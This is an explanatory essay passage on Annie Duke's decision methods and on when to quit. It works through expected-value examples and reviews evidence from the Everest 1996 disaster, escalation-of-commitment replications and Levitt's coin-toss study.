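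Accountability can also do harm if a group only asks about results. In an earlier interview with a16z, Duke and the investor Marc Andreessen agree that people get the most blame for an unconventional choice that fails, so employees learn to make choices nobody will criticise. Duke describes property investors who call a meeting when an appraisal comes in 10% below their model's figure but not when it comes in 10% above, although the model is equally far off in both cases. She recommends holding people to account for the accuracy of their forecasts, whether the result is better or worse than predicted.

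The replication projects don't compare the decisions of people in such groups with other people's, so they offer no direct evidence about whether the groups help. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review, reports that large replication-forecasting projects were 61% to 86% accurate. In one of them, repliCATS, participants work through a structured procedure in several rounds. The accuracy of the four markets that Gordon and colleagues pooled spans the same range, so these figures don't show that structured discussion beats betting. In both the markets and repliCATS, researchers also judged published findings, which is a different task from judging colleagues' choices.

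### Comparing options

Paul's main complaint about *Thinking in Bets* is that it corrects biases without explaining how to weigh conflicting considerations or gather data. Duke partly concedes this. She told a16z that it was "mostly a 'why' book", and she wrote *How to Decide* to explain the method.

She begins with what is wrong with a list of pros and cons. It doesn't record how large each item is or how likely, and people tend to fill it in to suit the choice they already favour. Jordan later found the list he had made before taking what he calls his worst job. The pros were "aspirational and the cons were delusional". Duke replaces the list with six steps, which Coaching for Leaders' *How to Decide* reproduces:

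1. List the reasonable possible outcomes of an option.
2. Say how much you like or dislike each one, given its payoff.
3. Estimate how likely each one is.
4. Weigh the chances of the outcomes you like against those you dislike.
5. Repeat this for the other options.
6. Compare the options.

Admired Leadership (2021) condenses the method to "preferences, payoffs, and probabilities".

Suppose a consultant is booking a train to meet a client. A fixed ticket costs $60 and a flexible one $100. If the meeting moves to another day, the fixed ticket is worthless and a replacement costs $140. If the client cancels, only the flexible ticket is refundable.

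| What happens | Probability | Cost with fixed ticket | Cost with flexible ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting goes ahead | 85% | $60 | $100 |
| Meeting moves | 10% | $200 | $100 |
| Client cancels | 5% | $60 | $0 |
| **Expected cost** | | **$74** | **$95** |

The fixed ticket is $21 cheaper on average. It stays cheaper until the chance of a move reaches 25%, so the 10% estimate doesn't need to be exact.

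Her preferences can still change the answer. If an unexpected $140 would leave her short of rent, she might reasonably pay $21 to avoid the risk. The flexible ticket might also let her catch an earlier train home, and no formula can determine what an extra hour with her family is worth. But she can see from the table that the hour would have to be worth more than $21 to change her choice. This answers a good part of Paul's complaint. Duke's method accounts for size and probability, but users must still decide how much of one good thing to give up for another.

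The other part of his complaint was about gathering data. In *How to Decide* (2020), Duke has readers finish by asking whether any information would change their mind and, if so, whether they have the time and money to get it. The consultant could ask the client whether the date is firm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the client calls it tentative. That answer would raise the chance of a move to 40%, while any other answer would lower it to 2.5%. With a tentative date, the fixed ticket would cost $116 on average, so switching to the flexible one would save $21. Asking is therefore worth a fifth of $21, or about $4, which is enough to justify an email but not an afternoon of research.

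Before paying, she can also run a premortem, in which she imagines that the plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Here, she would imagine that she had to buy a second ticket. The client may have moved the meeting, or she may have booked the wrong date or missed the train. The last two causes aren't in her table. If they raise the 10% to 14%, the fixed ticket is still the better buy.

A vivid list of failures can make each one seem more likely than it is, so she should put a probability on every new item. For the same reason, counting the reasons for failure people list can't show that premortems work. A convincing trial would compare how plans turned out with and without a premortem.

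### When to skip the analysis

Most decisions don't need this much work. Duke reports in *How to Decide* that the average person spends 250 to 275 hours a year choosing what to eat, watch and wear. Her Happiness Test asks whether the outcome is likely to affect your happiness in a year, a month or a week. The sooner the effect is likely to fade, the faster you can choose. You can also decide faster if you have little to lose, as with a long-shot college application that costs almost nothing, or if you can easily reverse the decision.

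Duke warns that small downsides add up when people repeat a choice, and gives the example of taking a free donut at work. A $21 difference on one train ticket hardly matters, but a consultant who makes the trip 50 times a year would lose $1,050 by always buying the wrong ticket. The consultant should therefore work out once which ticket to buy and reuse the answer.

Duke says that "when a decision is hard, that means it's easy". Someone torn between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome would be happy with either, so she can flip a coin. That works when the options are close in value. But two job offers may look equal only because the applicant knows little about either, and one could be far worse. She can guard against this by asking Duke's question about what information would change her mind before she acts on the coin flip.

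### Writing the forecast and reviewing it

The record should contain the options, the possible outcomes, their payoffs and probabilities, and the main facts behind them. Duke says that making this record isn't extra work, because a good decision process produces it anyway. The record should also specify when to review the forecast, so that a company doesn't rewrite its plans after one unhappy customer.

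Now suppose the client moves the meeting. The consultant has spent $200, twice the price of the flexible ticket, and feels she should have known. Her notes show that she listed this outcome and gave it a 10% chance, because 2 of her last 20 meetings had moved. The count is now 3 in 21, or 14%, which is still well below 25%, so she would buy the fixed ticket again.

She then separates what she knew when she bought the ticket from what she learned later. If the client had told her the date was firm, she has nothing to correct. If his invitation said "date to be confirmed" and she overlooked it, she made a mistake, and it would have been a mistake even if the meeting had gone ahead.

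Duke wants people to review good outcomes as carefully as bad ones, because a good outcome can keep them from noticing a mistake. Early in her poker career, she deliberately discussed hands she had won to find out whether she could have won more. People also need a record of the options they rejected. Andreessen's firm keeps a "shadow portfolio" of investments it nearly made, and Duke suggested adding a random sample of those it rejected outright. Each rejection may sound reasonable on its own, so reviewers can detect a habit of excessive caution only by looking at many of them.

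People can also use a collection of forecasts to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. When results take years, Duke advises forecasting the steps along the way. For example, an investor who must wait ten years to see what a start-up is worth can predict now whether it will raise its next round of funding. Duke also believes that people forecast more accurately when they expect this kind of review. The replication studies didn't test that belief, and none of them compared the decisions of people who followed her whole method with those of people who didn't.

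Even a careful user will need a long record to check their calibration. Of 20 events given a 60% chance, 12 should happen on average, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see anything from 8 to 16 about 96% of the time. A few months of notes can reveal an overlooked email or a missing outcome, but it takes much longer to tell whether the events someone gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

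## How to decide when to quit

Anyone with a job or project has to keep deciding whether to continue. In *Quit* (2022), Duke judges that choice, like any other, by its expected value from now on. Money, time and effort already spent are sunk costs, which shouldn't count because no choice can recover them. The decision should take into account what else the person could do with the same time, which is why Duke told an interviewer in McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time* that quitting speeds people up.

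Duke thinks people usually quit too late, though not always. According to the notes on another interview, Podknife's *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*, people quit too late once they have sunk costs and too early when things are going well. Professional poker players quit about 75% of the time, according to the same notes, but that comparison makes quitting look easier than it usually is. A player who folds gets new cards within minutes, while someone who resigns can't count on another job so soon.

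Resulting makes quitting look worse than it is. A person who abandons a project can see the money she has lost, but she rarely finds out what continuing would have brought. If stopping saved her from losing twice as much, the outcome doesn't show it. Stories about persistence make it look better than it is. Admired Leadership's *Quit* (2023), a summary of Duke's book, quotes her asking how we can learn from quitters we never see. People who persist and fail are nearly as hard to see. Suppose 1,000 people persist with ventures that each have a 2% chance of success. About 20 will succeed, and all 20 can truthfully say that they would have failed if they had given up. Their stories show that persistence was necessary, but not that it was a good bet.

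### Working out when to stop

Suppose two founders have spent $60,000 on a booking app for small hotels, and finishing it will cost another $40,000. They can sell the app for $120,000 if it succeeds, but it will be worth nothing if it fails. A client has also offered them a contract that would earn them $15,000 but take up the months they need to finish the app.

If they give the app a 40% chance of success, continuing has an expected value of 0.4 × $120,000 − $40,000 = $8,000. The contract is worth $15,000, so they should stop. The two choices are equal when $120,000 × p − $40,000 = $15,000, which gives p = 45.8%. Without the contract, they should continue at any chance above 33.3%.

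These sums leave out the $60,000 already spent. Founders who kept going because they felt they had spent too much to stop would end up $7,000 worse off on average. Sunk costs can also lead people to stop too early. At a 60% chance of success, continuing is worth $32,000, but founders who also subtracted the $60,000 would expect a loss of $28,000 and quit. A project that nobody should have started can still be worth finishing, especially near the end. If only $10,000 of work remained, a 21% chance of success would be enough to justify continuing.

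Duke also recommends doing the hardest part first, which she calls "monkeys and pedestals", according to Graham Mann's notes on the book. If the goal is to train a monkey to perform on a pedestal, anyone can build the pedestal, so building it first costs money without showing whether the monkey can learn.

Suppose the founders' app will succeed if it can read hotels' old booking systems and fail if it can't. They can test this in a month for $10,000 of their remaining $40,000, and the client will wait that long. The test has a 40% chance of working. If it works, they spend the other $30,000 to finish an app worth $120,000. If it fails, they take the contract, worth $15,000. The expected value is now −$10,000 + 0.4 × $90,000 + 0.6 × $15,000 = $35,000. If they build the easy parts first, they lose the contract and the expected value is back to $8,000. Testing first is the best choice at any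 chance of success above about 13%, provided that they stop if the test fails.

### Kill criteria and the outside adviser

Duke recommends setting kill criteria, the conditions under which people will quit, to make stopping more likely. Her criteria usually combine "states and dates", according to a quotation on Quotewise. The founders might write, "If the app can't read the old systems by 31 May, we take the contract." They should write this before they start the test, while they have less reason to make excuses for a bad result.

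A premortem can supply the conditions for quitting, as Duke notes in a passage on Goodreads' *Quit Quotes*, because each imagined cause of failure is something to watch for. On the Art of Manliness podcast, she discusses how rigid goals keep people from reassessing whether those goals are still worth pursuing. San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* lists two remedies besides kill criteria: repeating the cost-benefit analysis at set intervals and giving credit for partial progress. Wharton Executive Education (2023), in a guide based on *Quit*, likewise passes on a consultant's advice to celebrate early victories, however small. But if those victories are all pedestals, the easy parts of a project, celebrating them will make the project look healthier than it is.

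Duke's best-known example of a kill criterion is the turnaround time on Mount Everest, the hour at which climbers must start down wherever they are. On the night of 9 May 1996, Rob Hall, a commercial guide, led a group of 15 towards the summit, according to Dave Roos of History.com. According to *Timeline of the 1996 Mount Everest disaster*, they planned to leave at midnight, reach the top at about noon and return to camp by 6 p.m. The climber Ed Viesturs, who watched through a telescope from a lower camp, writes in National Geographic that the standard turnaround time was 2 p.m. Anyone who reached the top later would finish a six-hour descent well after dark.

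Late that morning, three of Hall's clients, Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke, were stuck behind slower climbers. They worked out that they couldn't reach the summit in time, turned back and survived. Hall stayed near the top with a struggling client long after 2 p.m., and both men died in the storm that followed. ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later* recounts that three members of an Indian expedition on the Tibetan side also kept climbing and died on the way down.

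The three clients' decision to turn back would have been just as good if the weather had held and they had given up the summit and gained nothing. Saying that the storm proved them right would be resulting. In the Alliance for Decision Education's *Everest and Extreme Decision-Making*, Duke and the expedition doctor Ken Kamler discuss why climbers should keep to a turnaround time instead of trusting their judgment near the top.

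Hall's death also shows that a criterion is of little use if nobody can enforce it. He was the leader, so nobody on the mountain had the authority to order him down. Duke's remedy is an outside adviser, whom the Podknife notes describe as someone who "loves you but doesn't care about your feelings". The adviser needs permission beforehand to say it is time to stop. In a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested a stronger version of this idea, in which someone other than the original decision-maker makes the later decision. They found conditional support for it as a way to reduce persistence with failing projects.

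### Do people really stop too late?

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continued investment in a failing choice. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 students at the University of Illinois managed an imaginary company's money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another manager had already chosen. After reading how the divisions had performed over five years, everyone split a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave more to the division chosen earlier if they had made the choice themselves, and more after bad results than after good ones. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning they invested more to avoid admitting a mistake.

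Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 Americans. On average, they gave the division chosen earlier these amounts:

| Who made the earlier choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Someone else | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

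Bad results made people cut funding, the opposite of what Staw found. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the $20 million.

After bad results, people who had chosen a division still gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited the choice, and Dhanda and colleagues take this as support for self-justification. But the gap was larger after good results, $2.47 million, when there was no mistake to justify. A simpler explanation is that people who chose a division had a reason to prefer it, whereas many who inherited the choice would have picked the other one.

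Other attempts to reproduce the finding have also gone badly. Singer and Singer (1986) used the condition in which Staw's students had escalated most, but their participants either reduced their commitment or split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who "simply invested more in more promising projects". FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

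Managers with reputations to protect may behave differently from students investing imaginary money, but the managers' behaviour is harder to interpret. In *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) re-examined data on professional basketball and stressed explanations compatible with rational behaviour. A team might keep playing an expensive recruit because its coaches see talent that his statistics don't yet show.

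Newer research suggests that the result of one project can affect the decision to stop another. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, asked 126 managers whether to launch an airbag sensor on which their imaginary company had spent €15.68 million. Launching it would cost another €3 million and earn €250,000 a year, half the company's minimum. Some managers had first read that they had backed a brake sensor that failed. The others had read that they had stopped one and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. This second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by 1.18 points on an 11-point scale, although both groups saw the same forecasts for it.

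This looks like resulting, since the managers learned nothing new about the airbag sensor. The effect was small, however, and every group read about an earlier failure, so the experiment can't show which of the two stories changed people's minds. Nickel and colleagues attribute the effect to anticipated regret, but in their second experiment, with 176 managers, such regret mattered only for some personalities. That explanation is uncertain too. In another of Dhanda and colleagues' replications, 568 people imagined betting on when a bus would arrive, and the prospect of learning that they had quit too soon didn't make them more willing to continue.

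The best evidence for stopping sooner comes from real decisions. Levitt set up a website for *Heads or Tails* (2020) where undecided people could decide by coin toss. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship, and surveyed people two and six months later.

On important decisions, people whose coin favoured a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make one. The tosses were random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike, and Levitt could attribute any difference in happiness to the extra changes. He estimated that changing raised happiness six months later by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale for the people the coin had swayed. That figure is the gap in happiness between the two groups, only about 0.24 points, divided by the 0.112 difference in the share who changed. If people quit at the right time, those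 who are undecided should do about equally well either way. The people swayed by the coin gained by changing, which suggests they had waited too long.

Some people delayed only briefly. Across all decisions, half of those told to change had done so after two months, while 75% of those told to stay as they were had done so. By six months, about 60% of each group had followed the coin toss.

The study has serious limits. All the participants were volunteers who were already undecided, and most heard of it through Levitt's *Freakonomics* work, so it can't show that people who are content with their jobs should leave. Participants reported their own happiness. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before 3,655 participants were due to get that survey. He also surveyed friends whom participants had named, and found that participants who obeyed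 the coin were more likely to reply to their own surveys. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if their coin had favoured a change, which would have been a more damaging bias.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* points out that quitting a job appeared to add 5.2 points of happiness out of 10, and warns that picking the largest figures from many tests exaggerates the benefit. With a standard error of 2.3, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to nearly 10. Most of the benefit went to people earning over $50,000, and almost none of it was present after two months. In the working paper, Levitt (2016) called the results "merely suggestive". The results also concern change in general rather than quitting alone, since the important decisions he studied included having a child and starting a business.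 The study gives undecided people a reason to lean towards change, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much they would gain.

### When to persist through bad results

strategy+business' *Could it be quitting time?*, a favourable review of *Quit*, credits Duke with methods for choosing the moment to stop more effectively. The hard part is choosing the criteria. Early results are noisy, and a person who quits at the first bad one may be resulting. A bad result should end a project only if it lowers the chance of success below the point at which the alternative becomes better.

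Suppose the founders can run only trials in hotels, none of which is decisive. They are 70% confident at the start and have time for two independent trials before the client needs an answer. An app that will succeed passes each trial 60% of the time, and one that will fail passes 30% of the time. One failed trial reduces their confidence to 57%, still above the 45.8% threshold for stopping. Two failures reduce it to 43%, below the threshold, while one pass and one failure bring it to 73%. Their criterion should therefore be to stop only if both trials fail.

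Even with this rule, the founders would stop 16% of the apps that would have succeeded and continue with 51% of those that would fail. If they stop after two failures and a rival later sells a similar app for a fortune, they still made the right decision. They should reconsider the rule only if the rival's success shows that their probabilities were wrong.

Some projects take so long to earn money that early revenue isn't evidence of whether they will succeed. A promising drug and a useless one both have no sales before approval, so "no revenue in the first year" can't distinguish them. The condition for quitting has to depend on a result that a healthy project would probably have achieved by the deadline and a failing one probably wouldn't, such as a response in an early trial.

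People also set criteria when they know least about the project. The founders might discover that hotels use three old systems instead of one, and that a month was never enough time. They should then be free to change the date, but anyone who wants to continue can find a reason like this. It helps to check whether the founders would have accepted the reason on the day they set the criterion, and the outside adviser can judge that better than they can.

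How strict a rule for quitting should be depends on whether quitting too early or too late does more harm. On Everest, a climber who turns back too late may die, while one who turns back too early can try again another year, so a fixed turnaround time makes sense even if it sometimes wastes a good chance. In a career, quitting too often can be the worse mistake. 80,000 Hours describes young people who change projects every 6 to 24 months and may never specialise or finish anything of value. Each move can look right on a forecast for the coming year, but an estimate of the value of staying has to include skills that take five years to become useful, which that forecast leaves out.
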